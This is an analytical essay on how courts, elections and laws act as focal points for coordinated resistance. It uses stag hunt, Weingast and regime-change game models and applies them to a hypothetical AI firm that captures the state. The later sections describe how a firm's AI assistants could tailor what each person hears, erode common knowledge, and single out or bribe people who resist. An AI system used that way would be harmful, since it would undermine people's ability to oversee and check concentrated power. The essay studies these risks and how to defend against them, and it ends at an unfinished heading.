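# Courts, Elections and Laws as Focal Points for Resisting a Dominant AI Firm

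## How a court without force can still matter

Constitutional courts, elections and written laws limit what people in power may do, but none of them can force a powerful ruler to comply. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their constitution, that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". The executive controls the use of force, the legislature controls public money, and judges need the executive's help even to enforce their rulings. Governments still obey courts that rule against them often enough that political scientists and economists have tried to explain why.

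One answer is that a ruling can give people a shared occasion to use the force they already have together. Most rulers can survive the anger of a few people but not the resistance of very many at once. Each person who might resist would rather do so alongside others. If each expects the others to act when a court rules against the government, a ruler who ignores the ruling risks mass resistance.

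The argument applies to any dominant actor, meaning a ruler, government or firm strong enough to impose its will unless many people resist together. A dominant actor commits a transgression when it breaks a limit on its power. Each person can then challenge it, at some personal sacrifice, or acquiesce.

### The stag hunt

In a coordination game, each person does best by matching what the others do, and there is more than one way to match. The version that best fits resistance is the stag hunt, which goes back to a story in Rousseau. Two hunters, Ann and Ben, each choose whether to go after a stag or a hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second; the numbers are only illustrative.

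| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither hunter gains by switching alone. In one, both hunt stag, and in the other, both hunt hare. Ann and Ben agree that the stag is better, but their agreement isn't enough to make them hunt it together. If Ann thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns her 4*p* on average, while hunting hare earns her 3 whatever he does. She therefore hunts stag only if *p* is above 3/4. If *p* is 1/2, she expects only 2 from hunting stag, so she hunts hare.

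In the same game, let "stag" mean *challenge* and "hare" mean *acquiesce*. If the dominant actor jails anyone who challenges it alone, the lone challenger's payoff drops from 0 to −5. Ann now challenges only if 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) is more than 3, which means that *p* must be above 8/9. The threat of jail makes it more dangerous to be wrong about one's neighbours, and that can be enough to prevent a challenge even though nobody's opinion of the dominant actor has changed. For this reason, a population that almost unanimously detests its government may not challenge it for years.

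The example of two identical hunters leaves out much of politics, above all that a ruler can pay some people to stay at home while robbing others. The political scientist Barry Weingast put that complication at the centre of the model he built in the 1990s. But the table already shows the basic difficulty, which is that people who want the same thing need some way to settle what they expect of each other.

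### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon, at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The students picked the station because it was the obvious place and they thought the stranger would pick it too, though a library or a bar would have worked just as well. In another question, two people had to name the same side of a coin to win a prize, and about seven in ten said heads. Schelling also had pairs write down claims on $100, which they would get only if the two claims totaled $100 or less. Of 40 people, 36 asked for exactly $50.

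A focal point is the option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Schelling's trials were informal, but later researchers reproduced the effect in controlled experiments with real money.

Whether something works as a focal point depends on who is choosing. Grand Central can't help two visitors find each other in New York if they have never heard of it. The same must hold for courts. Where people have seen crowds, newspapers and officials take a ruling seriously, each has grounds to expect the others to do so again. In a country where nobody has ever acted on a ruling, even a good judgment from a brave judge gives people little reason to think their neighbours will act this time.

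### Common knowledge

People need a prominent sign, and they need to know that the others have seen it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is *mutual* knowledge in a group if each member knows it. It is *common* knowledge if, in addition, each knows that each knows it, and so on without end. Students may all arrive at a class knowing that the teacher will be late, each thinking that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the teacher.

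Saying aloud what everyone already knows can change what people do, as a puzzle in the same entry shows. Some friends eat spare ribs, and two of them, Carla and Dan, get sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person has a messy face and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped theirs. Everyone already knew that someone was messy, because each diner can see at least one messy face. At the first ring nobody moves. Carla then reasons that if her own face were clean, Dan would have seen no messy faces, realised that the cook meant him, and wiped his face. He did not, so she must be messy too. Dan reasons the same way about Carla, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, it takes *k* rings.

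Without the announcement, they could have sat there all evening. Carla knew that someone was messy, but for all she could tell, she was clean herself. In that case Dan would have seen no one messy and would not have known that anyone was. After the announcement, Carla could be sure that Dan knew, and the whole chain of inference depends on that.

A court ruling can work like the cook's announcement. Months before the judges reached the case, people may have privately concluded that the government broke the law. But if they hear of the judgment publicly, each of them also knows that the others have heard it.

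Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argues that publicity matters separately from content. In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998) he argued that scholars should look at mass ceremonies, and even expensive television advertising, for the common knowledge they generate as well as for what they mean. He later described a relevant case in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*. A radio soap opera affected villagers' attitudes when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, and apparently only then, when each listener knew that others were listening. This is one programme, and a change in attitudes is far from rebellion. But the result is what the theory predicts, since the message was the same whether or not people knew that others were listening.

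Nobody works through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". Some philosophers doubt that strict common knowledge is attainable, and theorists have built weaker versions that replace certainty with sufficiently strong belief. A weaker version is enough for resistance, because Ann needs *p* to be above 3/4, or above 8/9, but it doesn't have to be 1.

### Where the idea came from

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in a 1989 essay, "Why a Constitution?", that constitutions are coordinating devices rather than social contracts. Peter Ordeshook credited him with this idea in *Constitutional stability* (1992) and used it to explain how constitutions become self-enforcing, meaning that people keep to them because they would be worse off breaking them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled the policing of rights as a coordination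 problem among citizens. On his account, democracy is stable only when it is in officials' own interest to respect the limits it sets on them.

Hardin restated his case against the contract metaphor in *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014). A contract is backed by a third party, usually the state, that will punish whoever breaks it, but a constitution has no such outside enforcer. Hardin thought a constitution lasts because establishing it was "a massive act of coordination", and getting everyone to coordinate again on different rules is so hard that most people are better off going along with the rules they have. The same difficulty that protects a good constitution from a would-be tyrant also protects a bad arrangement that has had time to settle.

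The economist Roger Myerson's model of leaders competing for power gives one reason a ruler would put up with a court that might one day rally people against him. These leaders have to recruit supporters, but a leader who wins is tempted not to pay the people who helped. Potential supporters know this, so a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only a few of them. A leader who organises supporters into a court that could bring him down can make promises they will believe, which makes him stronger as long as he needs people to support him.

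### Coercing, blocking and coordinating

An institution can restrain a dominant actor in three distinct ways, which people often conflate when they discuss whether courts or elections "work."

A court can coerce people when police carry out its orders, for example by evicting a tenant or seizing an account. Hamilton argued that courts depend on the executive for this force, and that the executive can refuse to provide it, most obviously when the order is against the executive itself.

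A court without force can still block a decision through procedure by declaring a statute void, much as a legislature can by rejecting a bill. The prospect of a block also works in advance. Hamilton expected legislators to tone down unjust laws if they foresaw trouble from the courts. But a procedural block stops only people who follow the procedure, so it does not stop an official who spends blocked funds anyway.

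A court can also tell people when to act together. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, gave the fullest account of how law can do this without central force. In their model, ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them or by ruining their reputations. This deters wrongdoing only if people agree on what deserves punishment, so they rely on a "classification institution", a person or body that labels acts as lawful or unlawful. They predict that people will follow the labels only if the institution has certain qualities, including clarity, openness and stability. Their examples of legal order without a centralised coercive force are ancient Athens, medieval Iceland, the merchants of medieval Europe, and gold-rush California before it had a state government.

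The examples are good evidence that law can work without a police force. They are weaker evidence about dominant actors, because traders and miners were mostly punishing people about as strong as themselves, and Hadfield and Weingast deliberately set aside the question of how to control a government. The harder question here is whether coordination can also restrain someone far stronger than any single challenger. Coercion and blocking are relevant here only where they affect coordination.

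### Weakened and captured institutions

A *weakened* institution is one that cannot enforce its decisions or that the dominant actor partly controls. For example, a court may have lost its budget, or a third of its judges may owe their seats to the ruler. Its rulings still depend to some extent on what the ruler did, so an outrageous act is more likely to lose in court than a lawful one.

A *captured* institution makes the decisions the dominant actor wants. A captured court still holds hearings and issues judgments on time, but the government would have won no matter what it had done. Hamilton warned that judges were in constant danger of being "overpowered, awed or influenced" by the other branches, and that judges might come to depend on those branches despite a "nominal and apparent separation".

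Neither a weakened court nor a captured one can make a ruler do anything, but the difference between them matters a great deal for coordination. If a weakened court rules against the government, people learn together that the government's case was bad enough to lose even there. A captured court never provides such a ruling. It may also discourage resistance, because a public judgment that all is in order gives each doubter a reason to expect the others to stay at home.

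Real institutions range from fully captured to fully independent, and one country can have institutions at several points in that range. A dominant actor might dictate the electoral commission's decisions and still have to guess how the appeals court will rule. From outside, a captured court can look exactly like an honest one that happens to agree with the government.

### A firm that rules through a captured state

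The older literature is about kings, presidents and generals, but a newer worry is that a company could become too powerful. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional American firm, Apex AI, that in 2029 builds a system able to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

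A few years later the president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival. The council produces economic models that forecast collapse if he does, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments that it serves the nation. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of the two companies' models. By 2035 the executives of the merging firms control the systems that carry the news, the advice and the government briefings, so they have no need to seize the council openly, though they could.

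Courts play no part in that story. If we add courts, elections and statutes that still operate, the result is a captured state, whose formal institutions remain in place while a private actor steers their decisions. Unlike most rulers, the firm also stands between people and their information, and between people and their government offices. It can alter what passes in either direction. A citizen harmed by a transgression might see only a refused permit or a stopped benefit, with a polite explanation from the firm's software.

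Each step toward resistance is then open to interference. People have to notice that something is wrong, a court has to hear about it, and the ruling has to reach the public in a way that lets everyone know that everyone else has received it. The last step could fail even if nobody lies. If each person learns of a judgment from a private conversation with an assistant, worded for that person alone, they may all know about it without knowing what the others heard, like the villagers who heard the soap opera without the loudspeaker.

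80,000 Hours calls the general danger "epistemic interference", the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. It says this is the least studied of the routes to concentrated power it describes, and that interference alone would probably not be enough to make a firm dominant. It also gives reasons why an Apex may never appear. Automated AI research may speed up progress less than some expect, so that rivals keep pace. Competition may give many groups equally good systems, and voters, journalists and regulators will fight to keep the power they have if they can see what is going on.

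Courts and elections can work as focal points against a dominant AI firm only while the firm still depends on people who are able to refuse. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings would be ineffective because people would have no labour to withhold and no force to exert. Myerson's reason for a ruler to tolerate a court would also weaken, since a leader with an automated workforce has far fewer supporters to reassure. In the terms of the stag hunt, there would be no stag left to catch, so even a public signal would not help the hunters.

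## Weingast's model of citizens who must challenge a ruler together

In a stag hunt, both hunters want the same animal and only have to trust each other. A ruler can disrupt their cooperation by robbing one and giving the other a share. Weingast used a game with such a ruler in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995) to study how some states came to leave people's wealth alone, and he returned to it in a 1997 article. Cason and Mui set the payoffs used here in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012) so that they could run the game with volunteers.

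### A single round

The players are a leader and two citizens, again called Ann and Ben. The leader moves first. He can leave both citizens alone, take from both, or divide and conquer by taking from one and paying off the other. Ann and Ben see what he has done. Each then decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to challenge him or acquiesce.

A leader who takes nothing from the citizens gets 6, and each citizen gets 8. When he takes from a citizen, that citizen loses 6 but the leader gains only 3, because half of what he takes is wasted. Under divide-and-conquer, he passes 1 of his 3 to the other citizen, the beneficiary. A citizen who challenges the leader loses 1 whether or not the challenge works. A transgression fails only if both citizens challenge, and then the leader gets nothing. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then Ann's, then Ben's.

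| Leader's choice | Both acquiesce | Only Ann challenges | Only Ben challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from Ann, pay Ben | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from Ben, pay Ann | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the leader takes from both Ann and Ben. They get 7 each if they challenge together and 2 each if they acquiesce, while a lone challenger gets 1. This is a stag hunt in which coordinating is fairly easy. If Ann thinks Ben will challenge with probability *p*, challenging gives her 1 + 6*p* on average and acquiescing gives her 2 for certain, so she challenges whenever *p* is above 1/6. The leader gets 12 if they acquiesce and 0 if they challenge together. If he thinks the chance of a joint challenge is above 1/3,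 he does better with the safe 8 from divide-and-conquer.

Suppose the leader takes from Ann and pays Ben. Ben has 9 if he acquiesces, whatever Ann does. He has 8 if he challenges alone and 7 if he and Ann challenge together, because he also loses his share when the leader is defeated. So Ben acquiesces even if he is certain that Ann will challenge. Ann can work this out, and she would lose another 1 by challenging alone, so she acquiesces too. The leader keeps 8, whereas he would have had 6 by behaving, so a leader who plays only once never behaves.

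A focal point such as a court ruling helps in a stag hunt because it raises *p*, but Ben's choice here doesn't depend on *p*. Hearing the judgment together with everyone he knows wouldn't change his decision to stay out. Promising Ann his help beforehand wouldn't work either, because she knows he will do better by breaking the promise.

The bribe isn't essential. If the leader took from Ann and gave Ben nothing, Ben would have 8 by acquiescing and 7 by joining a successful challenge, so he would still acquiesce. A ruler may need to bribe only a few people if most of the others are unaffected.

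### Many rounds

Ben might act differently if he thought about next year, so Weingast let the game repeat indefinitely. The *discount factor*, *d*, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to a player today. It lies between 0 and 1 and is low for people who are impatient or doubt there will be a next round.

Cason and Mui describe how Weingast's citizens can keep the leader in check with *trigger strategies*, in which one lapse causes a lasting change in behaviour. Ann and Ben each challenge every transgression, including those that hurt only the other, as long as both have always done so. The leader leaves them alone while this continues. If either ever acquiesces, both stop challenging for good, and the leader takes from both in every later round.

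Suppose the leader tests them by taking from Ann and paying Ben. If Ben challenges alongside Ann, he has 7 now and 8 in every later round. If he acquiesces, he has 9 now and 2 in every later round. Challenging therefore costs him 2 today, made up of the lost share of 1 and the challenge cost of 1, and it saves him 6 in each round after that. Today, those later savings are worth

6*d* + 6*d*² + 6*d*³ + … = 6*d*/(1 − *d*).

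Ben challenges if 6*d*/(1 − *d*) is more than 2. For that, 6*d* must be more than 2 − 2*d*, so *d* must be above 1/4. The leader then expects to end up with 0 if he transgresses and 6 if he doesn't, so he leaves both citizens alone and nobody has to challenge him. An outsider would see a law-abiding leader and a quiet population, and might conclude that the citizens' readiness to resist had no effect on his behavior.

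A threshold of 1/4 requires very little patience, but the threshold depends on the payoffs. If the bribe is *s*, the cost of challenging is *c* and the later loss per round is *L*, then *d* must be above (*s* + *c*)/(*s* + *c* + *L*). With no bribe, the threshold is 1/7. If the leader hands over everything he takes from Ann, it rises to 2/5. If he leaves the bribe at 1 but raises the cost of challenging from 1 to 5, it rises to 1/2.

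The argument holds even without the threat of permanent collapse, which seems too harsh to believe because Ann and Ben would both gain by forgiving each other and starting again. If acquiescing brought Ben just one bad round, he would lose 6*d*, which is more than 2 as long as *d* is above 1/3.

Ben will defend Ann only if he thinks the leader is likely enough to turn on him too. Suppose he believes that, if he acquiesces now, the leader will turn on him permanently with probability *q* and will otherwise pay him forever. He then expects 9 − 7*q* in each later round, compared with 8 if he challenges. When *q* is below 1/7, acquiescing is better both today and later, so Ben won't challenge however patient he is. A leader who can convince Ben that he is safe is therefore unlikely to face a joint challenge.

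### What a constitution adds

Ann and Ben's strategy of challenging every transgression requires them to agree on what counts as one. A merchant may regard a new customs duty as robbery while a landowner regards it as overdue. If the merchant takes the landowner's silence as betrayal, their alliance ends before any ruler has tried to break it. In the 1997 article, Weingast argued that citizens have difficulty resolving such differences on their own.

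Weingast's solution was a constitution, or a pact between rival elites, that defines the acts both sides will treat as transgressions. Some of those acts hurt only one side. The landowner agrees to resist unlawful duties on the merchant's goods, which he might otherwise accept, and in return the merchant agrees to resist unlawful seizures of land. They need to react to the same acts, but they don't have to like each other or want the same policies.

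A vague or lopsided list won't do this. The "legal attributes" that Hadfield and Weingast require of a classification institution matter here too: clarity, openness, stability and universality.

Ben has a reason to care about each of them. If the constitution bans "excessive" fines, he and Ann may disagree about which fines are excessive, whereas a ban on any tax that parliament hasn't approved leaves less room for disagreement. Ben is also giving up 2 today for the sake of later rounds, so a rule that may be gone by then is worth little to him. If a rule protects only Ann, he has no selfish reason to enforce it. And if the institution isn't open, Ann may have no way to put her case to it and Ben may have no way to learn how it decided.

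Hadfield and Weingast treat the rule of law as an equilibrium of people's beliefs and behaviour, not as something found in a court building or a text. They admit that they don't yet know how to build it where it is missing. The record of new constitutions suggests that drafting one is not enough. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, which summarises work by Sonia Mittal and Weingast, says the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

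### England in 1688

Weingast applied the model to the Glorious Revolution, in which the English replaced James II with William of Orange. The political elite was divided between the Whigs, who wanted to limit the Crown, and the Tories, who supported it and the Church of England. On Weingast's reading, Charles II practised divide-and-conquer in the early 1680s by rewriting the charters of towns that sent Whigs to Parliament. The Tories gained from this and went along with it.

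His brother James, who succeeded him in 1685, turned on the Tories as well. *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, recounts that James, a Catholic, threatened the position of the Anglican Church although Anglicans were his allies. He enlarged the standing army, promoted Catholic officers and tried to pack Parliament with loyalists, who could have voted him enough revenue to rule without it. By 1688 the Tories feared for the Church and the Whigs for Parliament, and they agreed to unite against him. In the game's terms, James could have kept a payoff of 8, but he tried for 12 and ended up with 0.

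Parliament then passed the Bill of Rights of 1689, which condemned specific royal acts, such as raising money or keeping a peacetime standing army without Parliament's consent. Weingast thought the settlement worked because it gave both parties the same list of acts to resist. A later king could no longer count on the Tories to stand by while he attacked the Whigs.

Weingast had earlier written about the same events with the economic historian Douglass North. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), they argued that a stronger Parliament, which represented wealth holders, made it much harder for the king to go back on his word. Their evidence came from capital markets. The Stuart kings had been unable to raise funds reliably, and North and Weingast linked the remarkable growth of government borrowing after the Revolution to the new institutions.

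Scholars dispute this account on several grounds. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports critics' arguments that the most important reforms came before 1688 and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. Cox still defends 1688 as a turning point, but because of different reforms. Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, also think the revolution mattered. They credit the party ministries that took over policy from the king's private advisers, and the Whigs who dominated those ministries and had a programme to modernise the economy. Their explanation seems to describe a victory by one side more than an agreement between two sides on limits on the ruler.

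*The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) rejects the coordination story outright. It argues that agrarian capitalism had produced elites who did not live on royal favours and therefore wanted equal rights under the law and open markets. On this view, the Revolution was neither a compromise nor the result of clever institutional design. The game can explain part of this, since Ben finds it easier to challenge when the ruler's favours are worth less to him. But if economic change explains why he challenged, the Bill of Rights deserves less credit.

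Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, comes closer to Weingast. He traces how elite coalitions formed and broke up over the issues behind the century's conflicts, using data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament. He concludes that the main achievement of the Revolution and the settlement after 1702 was a solid coalition of elites with settled views on those issues, more than secure property rights. Agreement may therefore have taken years to form after Parliament wrote down the limits.

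The case fits the model well, but Weingast knew the history when he chose the example, so it illustrates his argument more than it tests it. William also brought a Dutch army, whereas the model has no foreign ally who makes a challenge easier, and the Whig and Tory leaders were not ordinary citizens. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama model a society in which political actors can weaken a ruler directly by defecting, while ordinary people can do so only indirectly, by making governing so difficult that political actors defect. They find that groups with members from both levels are the most effective. Law may also coordinate people inside the government, as Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* about administrators who receive unlawful orders.

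### How the leader can win the repeated game

Patient citizens can restrain the leader in Weingast's game, but they won't necessarily do so. If Ann and Ben each expect the other always to acquiesce, the leader can take from both in every round, because neither gains by challenging alone, however patient they are. Cason and Mui point out another stable outcome, in which the leader takes from Ann and pays Ben forever.

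Repeated games often have this many equilibria. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) modelled a central government and its member states and found that almost any division of the gains between them could be stable. They used this as an argument for constitutions, which can help the states settle on an arrangement that lets them keep more of the gains. But because so many equilibria are possible, the model can show only that a constitution could move people from one to another. We need evidence from outside the model to know whether constitutions do this.

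Cason and Mui's main objection is that Weingast's citizens reward and punish each other for past actions, but his leader never punishes a beneficiary who turns on him. They consider a leader who starts by taking from Ann and paying Ben. If Ben acquiesces, the leader carries on. If Ben challenges, the leader makes him the victim in the next round and pays Ann instead. The leader leaves them both alone only if Ann then challenges on Ben's behalf, so that he has met joint resistance twice in a row.

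If Ben cares only about his own payoff, he never challenges this leader, because acquiescing brings him 9 in every round and the most he can get after challenging is 8. He will challenge only if he dislikes seeing the leader profit from Ann's loss, is patient, and is fairly sure that Ann feels the same way. If he is wrong about her, he becomes the victim in every later round. In Cason and Mui's experiments, leaders did target beneficiaries who had challenged them.

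Ertürk (2019) argues in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks. For example, a Tory who betrayed the Whigs might have to answer to the same king who had won him over.

Citizens can coordinate better if they can talk without the leader listening. Cason and Mui add a stage in which Ann and Ben privately tell each other what they intend to do. Their messages aren't binding, but there is an equilibrium in which the beneficiary truthfully says whether he is willing to challenge, and the victim challenges only after hearing that he will. Ann therefore no longer wastes effort on a challenge that Ben was never going to join. Cason and Mui infer that rulers have good reason to suppress clubs and other regular gatherings even when nobody there discusses politics, because people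 who meet often learn which of their neighbours would stand by them.

### Why a leader might want a court

Some leaders gain by letting their supporters talk to each other, because promises are easier to believe when a court can punish leaders for breaking them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) works out how much difference this makes. In its model, leaders need captains to fight their rivals, and they differ only in what happens when they cheat a captain.

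An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. A captain he cheats can desert him, but the others don't find out. If the captains meet at a court, they all learn of the complaint and can refuse to fight for the leader when the next rival appears. A stronger court can bring him down immediately.

In one of Myerson's numerical examples, an absolute leader can't credibly recruit anyone if he expects rivals to have more than about 12 captains. If he has a court that can only desert him at the next battle, the limit rises to about 16. Leaders whose courts can depose them end up with 30 captains each, and against such rivals the other two kinds of leader can't raise any force.

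A court or council of this kind may also enable a written constitution to constrain a ruler who does not fear the public. If he swore to uphold the constitution while recruiting his supporters, they may react to a violation as though he had cheated one of them.

Such a court protects only the people its members care about. Myerson notes that a leader may lose no support at court by cheating people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders. His argument also depends on frequent challenges from rivals, because a leader who rarely faces them can cheat his captains and keep what he saves for a long time before he needs anyone to fight for him. The captains' threat to desert him is then weak. Myerson also acknowledges that rulers like Stalin made their supporters so suspicious of one another that nobody could coordinate against them.

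### When the leader is a firm

Firms already divide and conquer. In Cason and Mui's example, a company offers poor terms to some unions and better terms to others, so that the unions no longer want the same thing. When airlines used bankruptcy courts to force concessions on particular unions, some workers responded by forming Airline Workers United, which brought together workers from different occupations and companies.

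A dominant AI firm could use the same tactic on individuals. Charles II had to favour the Tories largely as a group, through seats and town charters. A firm that supplies people's AI assistants, and perhaps their access to government offices, could set each person's price and level of service separately and change them overnight.

Bribes could also be much cheaper for an AI firm. In Weingast's game, the leader pays Ben out of what he took from Ann, so a larger bribe leaves him with less. Better access to software may cost a firm very little and still be worth a great deal to the customer. If Ben's share were worth 6 to him instead of 1, he would challenge only if *d* were above 7/13, or about 0.54. The firm could also punish a challenge by withdrawing a service that Ben needs for his job.

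How much this matters depends on whether Ben can go elsewhere. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the central government extracts more when its members would lose a lot by leaving, and it treats some members worse than others. A firm has little to threaten customers with if they can switch to an equally good rival within an hour, but it can demand much more if their records, habits and working tools are all tied to its system.

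Customers usually deal with a firm under their own names, so the firm can easily single out those who challenge it. Anonymity seems to matter, since beneficiaries challenged more than twice as often when Cason and Mui hid from the leader which citizen had challenged him. The firm might also carry the messages in which Ann and Ben would make their plans, and those messages help them only if they stay private. Employers have long been in a similar position. Cason and Mui mention an American lawsuit over whether employees could use company email for union activities.

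Individual treatment could also make the transgression harder to identify. Everyone could see that Charles was rewriting town charters, and a constitution could forbid it. If a firm makes Ann's service slower and more expensive while giving Ben a discount, neither may know the other's terms, and each change might have an innocent explanation. Hadfield and Weingast's attributes, above all universality, are then hard to satisfy because Ann and Ben no longer live under the same rule.

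Lawmakers could respond by making unequal terms the transgression. A statute might require the firm to publish its terms and offer them to everybody. That rule would be clear, and Ben would have a stake in it, since he could be the next to get a worse deal. But people like student discounts, and they want their bank to block a suspicious payment without blocking everyone else's. Each reasonable exception would make it easier for the firm to disguise an unreasonable one, and customers who benefit from special treatment would defend it.

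Much like Myerson's absolute leader, a firm that deals with every customer separately has trouble making people believe its promises. Ben has only its word that his discount will last. If he sees the firm change other people's terms without warning, he may well think the chance that it will change his is above 1/7, and he would then challenge it if he were patient enough. The firm could reassure him with a long contract, but he would trust the contract only if a court could enforce it. The firm may accept such a court while it has rivals, to win customers like Ben, but once the rivals are gone it has much less reason to accept the court or keep its word to him.

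## Rulings and election results as public signals

In Weingast's game, Ann and Ben both see everything the leader does. In a real country, most people see what happens to themselves and guess at the rest, including how much resistance the government could withstand. Economists study such guesses with a game in which a whole population decides whether to attack a regime. The game shows fairly precisely when a court judgment or an election result could change what people do, and how a dominant actor that delivered the news could affect the signal.

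### The regime-change game

Each person either attacks the regime or stays at home. Attacking lowers a person's payoff by *t*, a number between 0 and 1. If the share of people who attack is at least θ, the regime's strength, the regime falls and everyone who attacked gains 1.

| | Regime falls | Regime survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1 − *t* | −*t* |
| **Stay at home** | 0 | 0 |

Ann attacks if she thinks the chance that the regime will fall is above *t*. Suppose *t* is 0.5 and everyone knows that the regime's strength, θ, is 0.4. If Ann expects everyone else to attack, she does too, and the regime falls. If she expects nobody to attack, she stays at home, and it survives. Both outcomes are equilibria whenever θ is between 0 and 1, so this is a stag hunt with many players.

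Now suppose nobody knows θ exactly. Each person has only a private signal, an estimate with its own error. Ann bases hers on watching the local police, and Ben bases his on what he hears from a cousin in the army. This small change leaves only one equilibrium, in which the regime falls only if θ is below 1 − *t*. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, Edmond (2011) credits this result to the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin and uses it as the benchmark for his own model.

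The second equilibrium disappears because people use their own signals to predict what others will do. Someone whose signal suggests a strength of 3 stays at home, since even a unanimous attack would almost certainly fail. People with somewhat lower signals expect her and others like her to stay at home, which makes an attack look worse, so they stay at home too. Similarly, people whose signals suggest that a handful of attackers would be enough will attack, which makes an attack look better to people with somewhat higher signals, so they attack too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and everyone whose signal is below it attacks.

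Suppose Ann's signal is exactly at the cutoff. She must be indifferent, so she thinks there is a probability *t* that the regime will fall, which means that its true strength is below the tipping point at which it just falls. If the regime were exactly at the tipping point, the same errors would put a share *t* of people's signals above the cutoff, and these people would stay at home. The remaining 1 − *t* would attack. At the tipping point, the share attacking equals the regime's strength, so the tipping point is 1 − *t*.

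If *t* is 0.8, a regime with a strength of 0.3 is safe, although fewer than a third of the people could bring it down. This is true even if the private signals are almost perfect, because everyone may be nearly certain that the regime is weak enough to fall and still not be sure enough of what the others think.

### Adding a public signal

A public signal is an estimate that everyone receives and knows that everyone receives. If it is precise enough, both equilibria exist again. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, notes that its effect is out of proportion to the information it contains. Ann learns from it both something about the regime and what everyone else has just heard.

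The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let *a* be the precision of the public signal, *b* the precision of each private signal and *z* the strength that the public signal reports. If the errors follow a bell curve, and people start with no other information, the tipping point θ₀ solves

*a*(θ₀ − *z*) − √*b* · Φ⁻¹(θ₀) = √(*a* + *b*) · Φ⁻¹(*t*).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. As θ₀ rises, the first term on the left raises the left side and the second lowers it. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never less than √(2π), or about 2.51. If *a* is no greater than √(2π*b*), the left side always falls as θ₀ rises, so there is only one tipping point. If *a* is greater than √(2π*b*), some values of *z* allow three solutions, of which the highest and lowest are stable.

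With a private precision of 4, the public signal needs a precision above about 5.0 to create more than one tipping point. Suppose *t* is 0.5 and the public signal reports a strength of 0.5. If the signal's precision is 4, the only tipping point is 0.5, the same as without the signal. If its precision is 10, the regime falls at any strength below about 0.99 in one equilibrium, and only below about 0.01 in another. When the regime's true strength is 0.5, almost everyone attacks in the first equilibrium and about three people in 10,000 attack in the second.

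The precision a public signal needs rises only with the square root of the precision of people's private information. If private precision is 100, a public signal with a precision of just over 25 is enough, though its typical error is twice as large as that of the private information. But a public signal with a precision of 10 loses its special effect once private precision rises above about 16. An assistant that gave each person better private information about the government, even without lying, could therefore make an unchanged public signal less useful for coordination.

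The public signal makes a coordinated attack possible but does not guarantee one. Which outcome people expect depends on their shared experience, as in Schelling's example of choosing a railway station as a meeting place.

### What a judgment tells people about strength

A vote count fits this game easily. If 60% of voters turn out to have opposed a government that claimed to be popular, everyone learns something about θ, and with millions of ballots the error is small as long as the count is honest. A court ruling is harder to fit, because judges decide whether the government broke the law, while θ measures whether it could survive an attack. People can still infer something about θ from a ruling, because judges who rule against a government presumably think they won't be punished for it. Judges are also usually better placed than Ann to know who in the capital still supports the government.

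If everyone knows θ, a ruling can be a pure focal point, because there are two equilibria and people need only a cue to choose between them. But if people have only private signals, there is one equilibrium, and a cue that carries no new information about the game doesn't change it. A ruling then affects the outcome only if it changes what people believe about the regime's strength or the harm they risk by attacking it. If it made the police more reluctant to arrest protesters, so that *t* fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the tipping point would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 even if nobody learned anything about anyone else.

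### Elections as an agreed occasion for revolt

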